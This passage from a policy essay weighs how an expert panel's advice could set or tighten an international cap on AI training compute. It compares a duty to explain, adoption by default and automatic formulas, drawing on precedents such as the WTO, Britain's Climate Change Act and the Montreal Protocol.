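| Duty to explain | It stays at 10^24, and the council must publish its reasons |
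| Adoption unless two-thirds reject it | It falls to 3 × 10^23, because rejection needs ten votes |
| Automatic formula | It follows the formula, whatever the council thinks |

The case for pure advice is that people who answer to the public should make decisions about c and L. Scientists may also be franker when their advice doesn't immediately stop anyone's work, and governments will more readily agree to create a panel that can't bind them. But governments can ignore the panel's advice without penalty, as they have with the advice on asbestos. A compute cap becomes less restrictive as methods improve, so governments that ignore advice to tighten it are in effect choosing a looser limit.

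Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, ministers who set an emissions limit that differs from the one their expert committee recommended must publish their reasons. A compute treaty could likewise require its council to explain any departure from the expert panel's advice by stating whether it disputes p, c or L. If the council thinks the panel's p is too high, it should produce evidence, and the panel should have a right to reply. If the council puts a higher value on the lost models, that is its decision to make, and citizens can judge it.

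This duty to explain is easy for governments to meet, but it may also achieve little, because a council could publish two vague paragraphs about national security. The duty works best where parliaments and newspapers can punish a bad explanation, so it would put more pressure on the US government than on the Chinese government. It also needs a deadline, or the explanation may arrive after the training run has finished.

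If expert advice takes effect unless states vote it down, a recommendation to tighten the limit is adopted by default when governments are divided. This makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than a needless restriction. Morse and colleagues propose a mild version for the text of the UN panel's reports. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the 40 states voted to change it, and any state could add a footnote of dissent. The plan's weak point is that the final report would also need two-thirds approval, so 14 states could block the whole report even though they couldn't change a sentence of it. The working groups could still publish preliminary drafts of their own reports.

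The World Trade Organization shows the power and the danger of this approach. Since 1995 its members have had to accept a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Under the earlier system, the losing country could block the ruling. The United States came to believe that the appeal judges were exceeding their powers. It couldn't block their rulings alone, so it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals.

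The more force a treaty gives to expert advice, the harder governments will fight over who the experts are. If the panel's advice takes effect by default, its members should stay in office until they are replaced, so that no country can disable the panel by blocking new appointments. The default should apply only to advice that tightens the cap. If advice to raise the cap also took effect by default, a panel under a company's influence could raise it while the council argued.

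An automatic formula removes most of the politics from updating the cap. The treaty might divide the cap by three every year, so that 10^24 FLOP became about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Companies could plan ahead, and the reductions wouldn't need a vote. The formula helps even if its rate is wrong. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a fixed cap would be 36 times too loose after two years, compared with four times under the formula.

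A fixed schedule could also make the cap too strict. If restrictions on research slowed the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, the cap would be four times too strict after two years, and governments would be banning useful models for no benefit. Nor can a fixed schedule respond to a sudden discovery. After about fifteen months, the cap would fall to the amount of computation that the 16 unmonitored H100 chips allowed in MIRI's drafts could perform in a year, so the formula would have to shrink that allowance as well.

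Governments also tend to rewrite automatic rules once they become painful. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law to cut spending automatically if the budget deficit exceeded yearly targets. Congress relaxed the targets two years later and replaced the system in 1990.

Under another kind of formula, governments would agree in advance to tighten the cap whenever the panel's own estimate of p exceeded, say, 2%. They would settle c and L before anyone knew whose training run would have to stop, which is fairer than settling them afterwards. But panel members and lobbyists would all know that moving the estimate from 1.9% to 2.1% would trigger a ban. The experts in the 2024 survey were neutral on average (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, mainly because they considered current risk estimates too unreliable.

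### Would states give up control of a strategic technology?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect the arrangement to fail, because governments increasingly see advanced AI as a source of military power, and no nuclear state has let a panel of scientists set the size of its arsenal. Officials, not seismologists, chose the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The United States voted against the UN AI Panel even though the Panel's advice isn't binding.

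American law adds another obstacle. The members of the Montreal Protocol decide each year how much methyl bromide a country may use after the phase-out date. In 2006 a US appeals court held that such decisions, made after the Senate had approved the treaty, were not binding law in American courts. Judges could well treat a compute limit from a scientific panel the same way unless Congress passed a law to give it effect.

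The objection is convincing against a permanent limit that only experts can change, but much weaker against a duty to explain, which leaves the decision with governments. Adoption by default falls between the two. A government might accept default adoption because the same rule would bind its rival, particularly if it feared a secret advance by the rival more than a restriction on itself. It would also know it could leave the treaty, as most arms agreements permit.

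Negotiators could reduce the risk further by limiting how far the experts can move the cap. Governments might agree to keep it between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, let the panel's advice lower it within that range for ninety days at a time, and require a vote for any longer or deeper cut. Defence ministries would then know before signing how far the panel could lower the cap without a vote. The range would have to be wide enough to accommodate gains in efficiency. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell at the same rate would reach 10^23 in about fifteen months, and governments would have to negotiate again.
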